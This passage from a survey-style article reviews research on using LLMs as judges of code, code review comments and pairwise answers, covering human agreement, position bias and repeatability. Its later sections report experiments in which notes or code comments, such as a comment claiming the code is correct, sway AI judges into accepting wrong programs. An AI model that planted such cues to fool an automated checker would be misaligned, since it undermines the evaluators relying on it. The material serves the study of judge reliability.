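For the first check, the judge only had to compare a list of the files the agent needed to read with the log of what the agent did. The last check was much harder because, as Do and colleagues explain, the judge had to follow every action through a long log and work out whether the combined result met the requirements. All three judges disagreed with people in more than a quarter of cases.

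These figures are raw agreement, which can overstate how good a judge is when violations are rare. Wasted resources probably were rare, since in the full benchmark Gemini 3 Flash reported them in fewer than 20% of runs for 29 of the 30 combinations of agent, model and type of task. The result for reading files is more convincing because violations were common, with rates from 18.5% to 98.5%.

A question can be hard for a judge even when it has few possible answers. In the study by Ahmed and colleagues, one task was to label whether a code change had resolved a warning, with three labels to choose from. People mostly agreed on the labels, but the models did not. The task's prompts contained a lot of background information and were the longest in the study.

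Judges seem to do best when they can answer a question from one visible fact, such as a web address in a comment or a file the agent never opened. A team could therefore try splitting a broad question like "did the agent follow the instructions?" into separate checks for single facts. But some requirements depend on the combined effect of many actions, which no single check would cover.

### Whether a larger model is a better judge of quality

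*Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (Sivapiran and Uddin, 2026) reports a pilot on judging style and readability in which GPT-3.5-turbo matched a human annotator slightly better than GPT-4-turbo, the stronger model, did.

The pilot used 200 problems from CODAL, a benchmark that scores code out of 10 on qualities such as readability, style and efficiency. Sivapiran and Uddin compared three judges with the annotator and counted two scores as agreeing if they were within one, two or three points of each other. The table shows the resulting kappas.

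| Allowed difference | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4-turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 2 points | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| 1 point | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

A tolerance of three points is very loose. On a scale from 1 to 10, it counts 58 of the 100 possible pairs of scores as agreement, including a 5 and an 8. GPT-3.5-turbo's raw agreement of 85% at this tolerance is therefore less impressive than it seems. When the scores had to be within one point, no judge had a kappa above 0.4.

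The gap between the two GPT models is also uncertain. With 200 problems, each kappa has a margin of error of roughly 0.1, so the difference of about 0.02 at three points is negligible. The larger differences at one and two points could reflect one annotator's taste, and a second annotator might have preferred GPT-4-turbo's scores.

Crupi and colleagues compared the same two GPT models' scores with the median score of three people. GPT-4-turbo agreed with the human median much more closely on content adequacy. On fluency, GPT-3.5-turbo had the higher alpha in Java (0.41 to 0.29), but GPT-4-turbo did in Python (0.44 to 0.25).

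A stronger model may well be better at detecting what a summary leaves out, since that depends on understanding the code. Its judgments of style won't necessarily match a particular person's taste. The pilot is evidence against assuming they will, but it doesn't show that smaller models are better judges in general. All three judges in the pilot are also far behind the best models of 2026, so the results don't show how those models would do.

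Sivapiran and Uddin chose GPT-3.5-turbo as the judge for the rest of their study because of this pilot. Their finding that further training improved the quality of some models' code therefore depends on a judge they had checked against only one person.

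## Grading code review comments

A comment on a proposed change can be about a bug, a missing test, a slow loop or a confusing name, whereas a summary of a function can only describe that function. Several reviewers could read the same change, each raise a different problem, and all be right, so the comment a developer happened to write is a poor reference for grading other comments. It may cover only one of several problems, or none, because reviewers also ask questions, thank each other and argue about taste.

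Reviewers who notice the same problem may also describe it very differently. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a Python project, where new code read `keyboard[0][0]` before checking that it existed. A human reviewer warned that the input `[1]` would raise an exception. OpenAI's Codex warned that `[]`, `[[]]` and `[1]` could all cause errors. On similarity scales from 0 to 100, the two comments scored 0 by BLEU, 7 by ROUGE-L and 55 by an embedding-based measure.

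### What makes a comment good

A grader of review comments may be measuring any of these:

- **Likeness:** how closely the comment resembles the one a human reviewer wrote.
- **The same problem:** whether the comment identifies a known problem, in whatever words.
- **Usefulness:** whether the comment is correct and worth acting on, even if nobody else raised the point.

A code review tool can write comments that are rated as useful and still miss most bugs. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini Code Assist on 174 pull requests (proposed sets of changes), each of which had introduced a known bug. LLM judges rated 78% of the tool's comments as useful, but it found only 8% of the known bugs.

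Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Static to Dynamic*, found a similar split when they ran GPT-5.2 with and without PR-Agent, an open-source review tool. Using the tool raised the quality score of the model's comments, an average of relevance, informativeness and expression, from 0.72 to 0.88. But it lowered the model's F1 for finding known problems from 0.54 to 0.31.

### When people prefer the generated comment

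Similarity to a human comment is a sensible target only if the human comment is about as good as a comment can be. *On Assessing the Relevance of Code Reviews Authored by Generative Models* (Heumüller and Ortmeier, 2025) tested this on 280 requests from Code Review Stack Exchange, where programmers post code for review, users vote on the reviews, and the person who posted the code can mark one as accepted.

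ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a comment for each request. Four people, a mix of computer science students and professional developers, then ranked it against the three human reviews with the most votes. They saw the four comments in random order and without labels. The generated comment ranked first more often than second, third or fourth, and it ranked significantly better than even the accepted reviews.

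The four people's taste doesn't seem to have been unusual. Among the human reviews, they ranked accepted reviews above the others, and reviews with the most votes above those with the second and third most.

They may have been responding to style, though. Heumüller and Ortmeier told them to ignore it, but ChatGPT's grammar and wording were noticeably more polished than most people's. The study also left out any request that was longer than 1,000 characters or had a comment longer than that, which would have excluded the most detailed human reviews.

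Even so, the result is a serious problem for metrics that reward similarity to the human comment. Such a metric gives its highest score to an exact copy, so a better comment has to score lower. The experiment also gives reason for caution about using human preferences as a reference standard. If people reward polish, a judge that also rewards polish will appear to agree with them about substance.

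### The MCR-Bench comparison

Zheng and colleagues compared several ways of grading review comments before choosing one for their benchmark, MCR-Bench. The benchmark has 2,269 review tasks from real projects in five programming languages. Each task comes with a list of the problems that human reviewers raised. A model extracted these problems from the discussion, and people then checked them.

Zheng and colleagues randomly sampled 10% of the comments that language models had written for these tasks. Four developers, each with more than five years of experience, measured what share of the listed problems the comments identified. The researchers then compared this "hit rate" with scores from two conventional metrics and two kinds of LLM judge.

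One kind of judge read the code and the comment and scored the comment directly on qualities such as usefulness, relevance and clarity. The other, called a hit judge, also received a known problem and gave a yes-or-no answer on whether the comment identified it.

The measure of agreement was a quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size:

weighted κ = 1 − (observed average of squared differences) / (average expected by chance)

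| Grader | Agreement with the developers |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.21 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.27 |
| Direct score, Gemini 3 Pro | 0.55 |
| Direct score, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.58 |
| Direct score, GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.60 |
| Hit judge, Gemini 3 Pro | 0.67 |
| Hit judge, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.70 |
| Hit judge, GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.73 |

The hit judge with GPT-5.2 Pro agreed most closely with the developers. The question mattered more than the model. Switching from a direct score to a hit judge raised each model's agreement by 0.12 or 0.13, while the best and worst models given the same question differed by at most 0.06.

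Both kinds of judge are output-based, so the result supports Wang and colleagues' preference for written verdicts over conventional metrics, now with much newer models. Zheng and colleagues did not include embedding-based or probability-based judging, so the result is no evidence for or against either.

The test also favoured the hit judge, because the developers did the same task as the judge. A clear and useful comment about an unlisted problem would deserve a high direct score but have a hit rate of zero. The figures for direct scoring therefore measure how well a general quality score substitutes for a hit rate, not how well these models recognise a useful comment.

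The 0.73 is not comparable with an ordinary kappa from another study. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui, 2026) used Llama-3.1-70B to score review comments from 1 to 10. The model's ordinary kappa with human raters was 0.64 for clarity, 0.76 for conciseness and 0.85 for relevance, but its quadratic weighted kappa was between 0.97 and 0.99. Ordinary kappa counts all disagreements equally, while quadratic weighting squares the size of each one, so a one-point miss counts only 1/81 as much as a nine-point miss.

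### Choosing the better of two reviews

The hit judge comes from *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark built from 1,000 pull requests. Zeng, Shi and colleagues tested the judge in a way that favoured it less. Three experts read 1,000 pairs of generated reviews, each pair about the same pull request, and chose the better one by whatever criteria they liked.

The hit judge preferred the review that found more known problems with fewer false alarms. The direct judge gave each review a score from 1 to 10. Both used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly cheap model from 2025. The table shows the range of Cohen's kappa across the experts.

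| Compared with an expert's choice | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Another expert | 0.56 to 0.63 |
| Hit judge | 0.53 to 0.62 |
| Direct score from 1 to 10 | 0.31 to 0.45 |
| BLEU | −0.41 to −0.35 |

The hit judge agreed with the experts almost as well as the experts agreed with each other. This is stronger evidence for the hit judge than the MCR-Bench result, because the experts were not counting hits. Some of the hit judge's advantage over the direct score probably comes from having the list of known problems, which a team reviewing a new change would not have.

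BLEU agreed with the experts less often than chance would predict. If ties were rare and each side of a pair was better about half the time, its kappa of −0.4 means that it chose the same review as the experts in only 30% of pairs. Always picking the review with the lower BLEU score would have matched the experts about as well as the direct judge did.

The likely reason is that two of the tools in the study were older models trained on human review comments. They had learned to sound like human reviewers, and their BLEU scores were about 10 and 7, while every other tool scored below 2. But their F1 scores for finding known problems were only 6% and 7%. PR-Review, the most successful tool, averaged 19% despite having the lowest BLEU score.

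Zeng and colleagues also checked the hit judge's individual decisions. Three people and three versions of the judge examined 100 reviews and marked which known problems each review identified. Kappa was between 0.71 and 0.87 for every pair of raters, human or model. Both people and models seem able to match comments to known problems consistently.

The weakness of grading comments against a list of known problems is that the list may omit issues developers would want to hear about. Half of the pull requests in SWR-Bench are "clean", meaning that reviewers asked for no substantial changes and a search of later fixes found no missed bugs. Any comment on a clean pull request counts as a false alarm, even if a developer would have welcomed it.

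### Replacing the judge with tests

Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid LLM judges because their verdicts can vary with the prompt and from run to run. Their benchmark turns each human comment into a test and evaluates reviewers in four steps:

1. A model writes a test that fails on the original code and passes on the version the developers later fixed.
2. The reviewer being evaluated comments on the original code, without deciding whether to accept it.
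3. A coding agent, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, revises the code using those comments but without seeing the test.
4. The reviewer gets credit if the revised code passes the test.

Models still affect the scores, even though no model gives the final verdict. GPT-5.2 selected the comments and wrote the tests, and a reviewer's score depends on how the coding agent acts on the review. The agent might fix a problem that the review never mentioned, or fail to act on a comment that a person would have understood.

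The method also discards most of the data. Zhang and colleagues kept only 234 of the 1,313 human comments they started with. They dropped comments that a test could not check, comments for which GPT-5.2 could not produce a working test, and comments that the coding agent could not act on successfully. Because of the last filter, the human reviews in the benchmark have a pass rate of 100%, so that figure does not measure how good human reviewers are.

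Only 42 of the 234 tests run the code. The other 192 inspect the source text, which can tie them to one solution. In one example, a new database field limited entries to 200 characters. The human reviewer wanted a different type of field with no limit, while Claude Code also pointed out the limit but suggested raising or documenting it. An LLM judge decided that both had raised the same concern, but the test failed because it looked for the name of the field type the human reviewer wanted.

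Zhang and colleagues present this as a failure of the LLM judge, but the judge was right if the aim is to check whether the reviewer noticed the problem. The test measured whether the review led to the human's solution, a stricter standard that would be fair if that solution were the only good one.

Two of the researchers checked the tests for 50 pull requests, assessing whether each test captured the human comment. They agreed with each other 84% of the time. Some tests covered only part of the comment, and others fit one implementation too closely.

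| Reviewer | Comments written | Tests that run code | Tests that inspect text | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1,336 | 38.1% | 30.7% | 32.1% |
| Devin | 1,344 | 31.0% | 23.4% | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 524 | 38.1% | 19.8% | 23.1% |
| Codex | 324 | 38.1% | 16.1% | 20.1% |

Claude Code's lead comes mostly from the tests that inspect text. On the tests that run code, it passed 16 of 42, the same as PR-Agent and Codex, while Devin passed 13. Claude Code also wrote four times as many comments as Codex, and the benchmark doesn't penalize wrong or trivial comments.

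The tools also get no credit for a good comment on something the human reviewer didn't mention. Two annotators read 92 of the tools' comments and considered 77 (84%) useful. The low pass rates therefore mostly show that the tools raised different points from the human reviewers.

### How well judges recognise a useful comment

Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, tries to grade generated comments fairly even when no human reviewer made the same point. An LLM judge labels each comment "confirmed" if it matches a human comment, "plausible" if it is correct but new, and "fabricated" if it is false or refers to code that isn't there. A plausible comment does not count as a false alarm.

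Kumar labeled 30 comments under the same rules as the judge, without seeing its labels. The two sets of labels agreed with a kappa of 0.75, but with so few comments the margin of error is about 0.2 either way. On a separate set of 127 comments, two judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with a kappa of 0.62.

Pereira and colleagues used similar labels but a better answer key. They took bugs that developers had later reported and fixed, and traced each one to the pull request that introduced it. The original reviewers had presumably missed these bugs, so similarity to their comments would not show whether a new comment had found one.

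Three experts labelled each of 60 review comments written by GPT-5.2 as identifying the known bug, making another valid suggestion, or being noise. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the judge, matched the experts' majority label on 72% of the comments, while pairs of experts agreed with each other on 48% to 75%. The judge therefore looks about as reliable as a person, but on 17 of the 60 comments it chose a label that no expert had chosen. Those errors are hard to explain as differences of opinion among reviewers.

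Pereira and colleagues conclude from the Alternative Annotator Test that the judge is a justified substitute for an individual expert. The test leaves out one expert at a time and checks whether the judge or that expert agrees better with the others. It adds a margin, ε, to the judge's score because experts cost more. The judge beat none of the three experts with ε at 0.2 or below, two at 0.3, and all three at 0.5. The conclusion therefore depends on how much accuracy a team would give up to save the experts' time.

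The choice of judge also matters far more for usefulness than for known bugs. Three models graded the same comments from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini:

| Judge | GPT-5.2: bugs found | GPT-5.2: useful comments | GPT-5-mini: bugs found | GPT-5-mini: useful comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.4% | 81.7% | 21.3% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.0% | 99.1% | 25.9% | 95.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.3% | 77.8% | 23.0% | 36.6% |

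The judges' estimates of GPT-5-mini's detection rate differed by at most five percentage points, but the share of its comments they rated useful ranged from 37% to 96%. GPT-5.4 gave all nine systems in the study, including Google's, the highest usefulness rate of any judge, so it was not simply favouring models from its own family.

The prompt probably contributed to the high figures. It told the judge to label a comment as noise "only" if it was really annoying or unhelpful, and as valid otherwise. A judge that follows this instruction closely will label nearly every comment valid, while a stricter one will apply its own standard for what is worth a developer's time. A team that wants to measure usefulness would need to define it more precisely and check the judge against its own developers. The experts checked only Claude Sonnet 4.5, so their labels don't show which of the three usefulness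 rates is most accurate.

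## Choosing between two answers, and what sways the choice

Most of the judges described so far graded one piece of work at a time. In pairwise judging, the model reads two answers to the same task in one prompt and names the better one, or sometimes declares a tie. Researchers use this to compare systems, and coding agents use it to pick one of several candidate patches. The judge doesn't have to decide what deserves a 4 out of 5, but the order of the answers in the prompt can affect its choice.

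### Accuracy, consistency and repeatability

Studies of pairwise judges report three different measures:

- **Accuracy** is the share of verdicts that match the reference standard.
- **Consistency under a position swap** is the share of pairs for which the judge gives the same verdict on the answers in both orders.
- **Repeatability** is the share of pairs for which the judge gives the same verdict when it receives an identical prompt again.

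If there are no ties and each answer comes first half the time, a judge that always picks the first answer has perfect repeatability, no consistency and 50% accuracy. A judge that always picks the longer answer is perfectly repeatable and consistent, but wrong whenever the shorter answer is better.

So a consistent judge may still be wrong. An inconsistent judge, however, can't be very accurate. If its verdict on a pair changes with the order, at most one of the two verdicts is right, so over both orders:

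highest possible accuracy = (1 + consistency) / 2

Swapping the order of two answers exposes a judge's preference for a position, but not an unjustified preference for one of the answers. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) found both kinds of preference in tests that were not specific to software. The tests used 60 pairs of answers that met the same requirements in different words, so the right verdict was always a tie. Llama-3.1-8B never declared a tie. It chose the same position in both orders for 58 pairs and the same answer for the other two. Qwen2.5-14B had almost as many false preferences, but it chose the same position for 32 pairs and the same answer for 27.

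Both models correctly judged all 40 pairs of identical, non-blank texts to be ties, so testing them only on identical answers would have revealed no problem with either.

### What Wang and colleagues found

Wang and colleagues paired up the three answers to each instruction, which gave 150 pairs per task. They showed the judge each pair in both orders and let it choose either answer or a tie, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. The table gives the judge's accuracy and how often it made the same choice after the order was swapped, both as percentages.

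| Judge | Translation: accuracy | Agreement | Generation: accuracy | Agreement | Summarization: accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with BatchEval | 65.3 | 21.3 | 52.7 | 24.0 | 36.3 | 38.0 |
| GPT-4o with G-Eval | 64.7 | 17.3 | 54.7 | 15.3 | 34.3 | 32.7 |
| GPT-4o, plain | 57.3 | 13.3 | 49.3 | 13.3 | 25.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5, plain | 51.0 | 10.7 | 48.3 | 16.7 | 26.7 | 16.7 |
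| Prometheus 2 (47B) | 33.7 | 35.3 | 37.7 | 31.3 | 42.0 | 26.0 |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 36.0 | 78.7 | 34.7 | 72.7 | 31.7 | 56.0 |

No judge reached 55% accuracy on code generation. The most accurate judges on translation and generation had agreement below 25%. Llama 2 had by far the highest agreement but was barely more accurate than guessing. Wang and colleagues therefore advise developers to score answers one at a time.

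The rule for ties makes the accuracy figures hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues derived the human verdicts from each answer's average human score, not from direct comparisons, and called a pair a tie if the averages differed by less than 0.5, which made about a third of the pairs ties. If one rater gave an answer a single extra point and the other rater scored the two equally, the pair had a winner, and a judge that called it a tie was marked wrong. A judge that never declared ties could not score above about 67%, so 65% here is better than 65% on a choice between two options.

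The rule may also have favoured G-Eval. This method scored each of its 20 sampled verdicts as 1, −1 or 0 and declared a tie if the average was between −0.7 and 0.7. A vote of 17 to 3 produced a winner, but 16 to 4 was a tie. The researchers chose 0.7 because it, too, made about a third of the pairs ties. GPT-4o with a plain prompt had no such adjustment, so part of G-Eval's seven-point lead on translation could come from declaring roughly the right number of ties.

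A reply without a readable verdict also counted as a tie. A judge that never gave one would have had about 33% accuracy and 100% agreement, fairly close to Llama 2's results.

A more serious problem is that some of the agreement figures are impossible if they measure consistency as described. With 21.3% agreement on translation, BatchEval could be right at most 60.7% of the time across both orders, yet its reported accuracy is 65.3%. The reported accuracies of G-Eval and plain GPT-4o on that task also exceed the limits implied by their agreement figures.

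One possible explanation is that the calculation compared the labels "First" and "Second" without allowing for the swap. A judge that chose the same answer both times would then count as disagreeing with itself, and Llama 2's high figure would mean that it favoured a position or declared many ties. This is only a guess, but the low figures are not good evidence that GPT-4o chose a different answer after the swap for most pairs.

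### Pairs with one right answer

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, avoided the problem of human ties by building pairs in which one answer was correct and the other was not. They started with 1,055 programming contest problems and had strong models of the time, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, write the answers. The benchmark has 5,352 pairs of three kinds:

- **Code generation (2,103 pairs).** The models wrote several programs for each problem. A program that passed all the tests was good, and one that failed any test was bad. Each pair has one of each, chosen at random.
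- **Code repair (2,409 pairs).** The models received a failed program with its error message and tried to fix it. The same tests sorted the fixes into good and bad.
- **Unit tests (840 pairs).** The models received a problem and a test input and had to predict the correct output. Each pair has one test with the right output and one with a wrong output, for different inputs.

The researchers dropped any problem for which every answer was right or every answer was wrong. General-purpose judges had to solve the problem themselves before comparing the answers, and could not declare a tie. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, so guessing would give 50%. These are some of the 26 judges:

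| Judge | Generation | Repair | Unit tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.2% | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 76.9% | 78.2% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2% | 71.5% | 54.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% |
| Self-Taught (70B, trained as a judge) | 57.4% | 59.9% | 51.7% |

The first four models in the table are reasoning models, unlike the last two. Qwen3-8B beat the 70B judge on all three tasks. The reasoning models are also newer, so the table can't show how much of their lead comes from reasoning.

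Training methods are easier to compare between models that share a starting point, as some of these do. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, averaged 64.7% over the three tasks. A version trained further as a judge averaged 63.1%, and one trained further to solve maths and coding problems averaged 73.9%. Training in solving problems seems to have improved judgments of correctness more than training in judging did. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the data used to train judges contained too little code.

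Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 99% of the easy generation pairs and 62% of the hard ones. But the researchers defined "hard" by how many of the top judges got a pair wrong, which partly accounts for the low scores on the hard pairs and explains why many judges scored below 50% on them.

Moving the correct answer from one position to the other changed accuracy by up to 14%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on all three tasks when the correct answer came second. Qwen3-32B favoured the first position on generation and the second on repair, so a team can't measure position bias on one task and assume it applies to another. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected by position. Accuracy also varied with which model had written the answers, which matters when a judge compares two systems.

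Small errors add up when a judge has to find the best of several candidates. In another test, Jiang and colleagues sampled five programs per problem and gave the judge credit only if it preferred a correct program to every incorrect one. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed this 82% of the time with programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 42% of the time with its own. AceReason-Nemotron-14B did clearly worse than Qwen3-14B on this test, although the two had similar accuracy on single pairs. The researchers attribute the difference to AceReason's stronger preference for answers in a particular position.

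### Single scores or pairs

Jiang and colleagues also had ten open reasoning models score each program separately from 1 to 5, then counted the higher-scoring program as the judge's choice. Between 37% and 60% of the pairs ended in a tie. The table shows four of the ten judges on code generation. The fourth column of figures gives each judge's calculated accuracy if a coin toss settled its ties.

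| Judge | Right | Wrong | Tied | Right with coin tosses | Right when judging pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 46.1% | 7.3% | 46.6% | 69.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.5% | 7.6% | 46.9% | 68.9% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.5% | 11.4% | 49.2% | 64.1% | 74.9% |
| DeepCoder-14B | 27.1% | 16.6% | 56.3% | 55.2% | 65.9% |

Ties account for much of the gap, but pairwise judging was still ahead for all ten models, by 3 to 22 points, when ties were settled by coin toss. However, when QwQ-32B gave two programs different scores, the correct one got the higher score 86% of the time. Those were probably the easier pairs, but a difference in single scores is still useful.

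This result reverses the advice to score answers singly, but only when a team has two candidates, good reason to think that one of them works, and a reasoning model as the judge. In that case, the team should show the judge both answers, in both orders. The original advice had weak support for this case because Wang and colleagues compared correlations for single scores with accuracy for pairs, which are different measures. They did not use the single scores to choose between answers.

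Pairwise judging can't replace single verdicts when the question is whether to accept a patch, because both candidates may be wrong. Every pair in CodeJudgeBench had exactly one correct answer. The test of single scores also used a coarse scale and left out closed frontier models. Averaging repeated scores, as G-Eval does, would probably have broken many of the ties.

Allowing ties in pairwise judging can make the judge miss real differences. When Usami and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B a stricter prompt, its false preferences between equally good answers fell from 26% to zero. But when one answer was better by one requirement, it picked that answer only 50% of the time, down from 94%, because it called many of those pairs ties.

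### Notes about an answer

A judge may also see information about the answers that has nothing to do with whether they work. *Bias in the Loop* uses the pairs from CodeJudgeBench to test whether such information sways the choice. Besides swapping the answers' positions, the researchers added one of eleven short notes to the prompt, without changing the code. Each note described the first answer differently from the second, covering things like tone, length, popularity with developers, and which system had written the answer.

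The judges were two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, and a GPT model whose version the paper doesn't name. The table shows accuracy on code generation with some of the notes. To save money, the researchers tested GPT only with the correct answer first.

| Note about the first answer | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, first correct | Second correct | Qwen3-4B, first correct | Second correct | GPT, first correct |
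|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 44.3% | 67.5% | 75.4% | 80.0% |
| Confident in tone | 92.6% | 8.4% | 76.4% | 66.9% | 88.9% |
| A refined version | 86.9% | 16.8% | 76.7% | 65.5% | 89.2% |
| Follows expert advice | 78.1% | 23.9% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 84.2% |
| Long and detailed | 30.4% | 72.1% | 57.6% | 80.2% | 70.0% |

With the note about tone, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the first answer about 92% of the time, whether it was right or wrong. Its average accuracy over the two arrangements only fell from 53% to 51%, and Qwen3-4B's stayed at about 72%. The note made the first answer more attractive but didn't change how well either judge could tell the answers apart. A study that tested only one arrangement could have reported a large improvement or a large drop in accuracy, depending on the arrangement.

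The GPT results are therefore ambiguous, because the rise from 80.0% to 88.9% may only reflect a stronger preference for the first answer, which happened to be correct. The falls in accuracy show the same sensitivity. On unit tests, for example, a note about irrelevant formatting and trivia in the correct answer lowered GPT's accuracy from 77.5% to 61.0%.

The note about length made all three judges less likely to choose the first answer. This doesn't contradict GPT-4o's apparent preference for a long code summary, because the note described the answer as long without changing the code. A note that the answer came from the judge's own model family had little effect on the judges' choices in code generation. Crupi and colleagues likewise found little sign of self-preference in judges that weren't told who had written the code.

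The accuracy figures for Qwen3-4B cover only the 44% of pairs on which it gave a usable verdict. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B gave one on 99% of the pairs.

### When repeatability is a bad sign

The researchers also ran each prompt twice with the same settings. Without any note, GPT repeated its choice on 85% of generation pairs, 93% of repair pairs and 70% of unit-test pairs. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B did so on 59%, 66% and 50%. Random choices would match half the time, so a single verdict on a unit test from the smaller model carried almost no information.

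The note about a confident tone raised Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's repeatability on generation from 59% to 86%. But a judge that picks the first answer 92% of the time, regardless of the code, would repeat itself by chance on

0.92² + 0.08² = 0.85

or 85% of pairs. Nearly all of its repeatability could therefore come from the bias. GPT showed a milder version of this on unit tests, where the note about formatting and trivia raised repeatability from 70% to 82% while lowering accuracy.

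Usami and colleagues cite similar findings by Norman and colleagues, who documented judges that were highly repeatable but biased towards one position. Repeating the same prompt measures random variation, but it can't reveal an error that the judge makes every time. A team that can run the judge only twice should swap the order of the answers on the second run.

### Comments and names inside the code

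*Bias in the Loop* placed its notes outside the code, while Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, changed the code's appearance. They took 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect human-written program for each problem. They removed all the comments, then made six kinds of change that did not affect what a program does. Four added comments, one replaced the variable names with random letters, and one added a function the program never used.

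The judges assessed each program on its own, so position could not affect the verdict. The table shows some of the Java results. The rates at which judges accepted wrong programs are calculated from their reported accuracy on incorrect programs.

| Version of the program | GPT-4o: correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: correct accepted | Wrong accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.5% | 36.7% | 61.7% | 15.2% |
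| Comment claiming the code is correct | 91.8% | 49.0% | 79.3% | 34.5% |
| Random variable names | 84.8% | 44.2% | 70.8% | 25.0% |
| Comments describing the wrong task | 59.8% | 21.5% | 43.2% | 13.7% |

A bare claim of correctness more than doubled the share of wrong programs that Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted. Claude also accepted more of the correct programs, so its Youden's J barely moved, from 0.47 to 0.45. As with the notes about tone, the claim mainly affected the judge's leniency. Misleading comments lowered J more, to 0.30 for Claude and from 0.50 to 0.38 for GPT-4o, because both judges rejected many more working programs.

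The judges had to decide whether the program solved the problem, so a comment describing the wrong task was irrelevant, although a human reviewer might reasonably object that it would confuse the next reader of the code. The result for random variable names is stranger, because such names make code harder to read, yet both judges accepted more wrong programs that had them. Moon and colleagues found that longer names strengthened this effect.

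Comments implying that an expert wrote the code had little effect on either judge in Java. Comments implying that a beginner wrote it made GPT-4o accept fewer programs of both kinds. Asking the judges to write test cases before deciding did not remove the biases.

Comments can also help a judge. In CodeJudgeBench, removing them lowered average pairwise accuracy from 70.3% to 69.3%, though Claude Sonnet 4 and QwQ-32B became slightly more accurate. Those comments came from models that were trying to solve the problem, so they were presumably more honest than the ones in the experiment. A team that doesn't trust the source of the code has more reason to remove comments, and would probably lose little accuracy by doing so.

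### What developers choose

Correctness is only one reason developers choose one answer over another. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) compared the choices of 13 judges with those people had made while using coding tools. They used about 500 pairs of answers for each of three settings: completing code in an editor, editing code on request, and answering questions in a chat.

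They report accuracy in two ways. The first figure in the table leaves out pairs on which the judge's choice changed with the order of the answers. The second, in brackets, covers all pairs and appears to count those changes as errors.

| Judge | Completion | Edits | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1% (55.6%) | 54.0% (38.8%) | 64.5% (52.4%) |
| GPT-5 | 62.7% (54.2%) | 53.4% (40.8%) | 62.3% (51.6%) |
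| GPT-5 mini | 62.2% (51.4%) | 53.8% (41.6%) | 65.6% (57.6%) |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% (38.6%) | 54.1% (34.6%) | 63.6% (49.0%) |

If the bracketed figures do count changes as errors, GPT-5 made the same choice in both orders on about 86% of completions and GPT-4o on about 72%. Position still affected these judges, but far less than the agreement figures from Wang and colleagues suggest. In that case, a bracketed figure below 50% isn't necessarily worse than guessing, because a judge that guessed afresh each time would be right in both orders on only 25% of pairs.

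The best judge in each setting was 6 to 18 points better than a coin toss on the pairs where its choice was stable. Human annotators looked at 30 pairs from each setting, and their majority choice matched the original user's on 83% of completions, 67% of edits and 70% of chats. With so few pairs, each of these figures has a margin of error of at least 13 points. The annotators' advantage over the models looks real for completions but could be small or absent in chat.

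To find out why the judges and developers disagreed, Mittal and colleagues worked in three steps:

1. GPT-4o described how the answers in sample pairs differed, and three engineers explained their own choices. A model merged these into a list of qualities, such as clarity and error handling.
2. GPT-5.1 marked which answer in each pair was better on each quality.
3. A statistical model estimated how much weight each quality had in the developers' choices and in each judge's choices.

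In the editor, the judges gave more weight than developers to whether the code was logically right for the task, and less to whether it was explicit and clear. In one example, two completions began a function that processes a list of stock prices. One set the first result explicitly, while the other left that to the main loop. The developer chose the explicit version, but five of the eight judges with a stable choice preferred the other. The judges also gave clarity too little weight when comparing edits. In chat, they favoured longer explanations of the code, while people preferred shorter ones with more detail specific to their problem.

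The weights show which qualities go along with a choice but not what caused it, and they depend on GPT-5.1's marks. When a judge and a person differ, the judge is not always wrong. Developers usually accept a completion before testing it, so a judge that gives more weight to whether the code works may disagree with the developer and be right. The preference for long explanations in chat is harder to defend, because the person asking knows best how much explanation they want.

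## Whether more steps, more judges or running the code improves the verdict

The simplest LLM judge reads the work once and writes one verdict. Researchers have tried to improve on this by having the model work in more steps, by combining several verdicts, and by giving the judge more information, such as the project's files or the results of running the code. They tested many of these methods on models from 2024 or on small open models, so the reported gains may not hold for a frontier model of 2026.

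### More steps in the prompt

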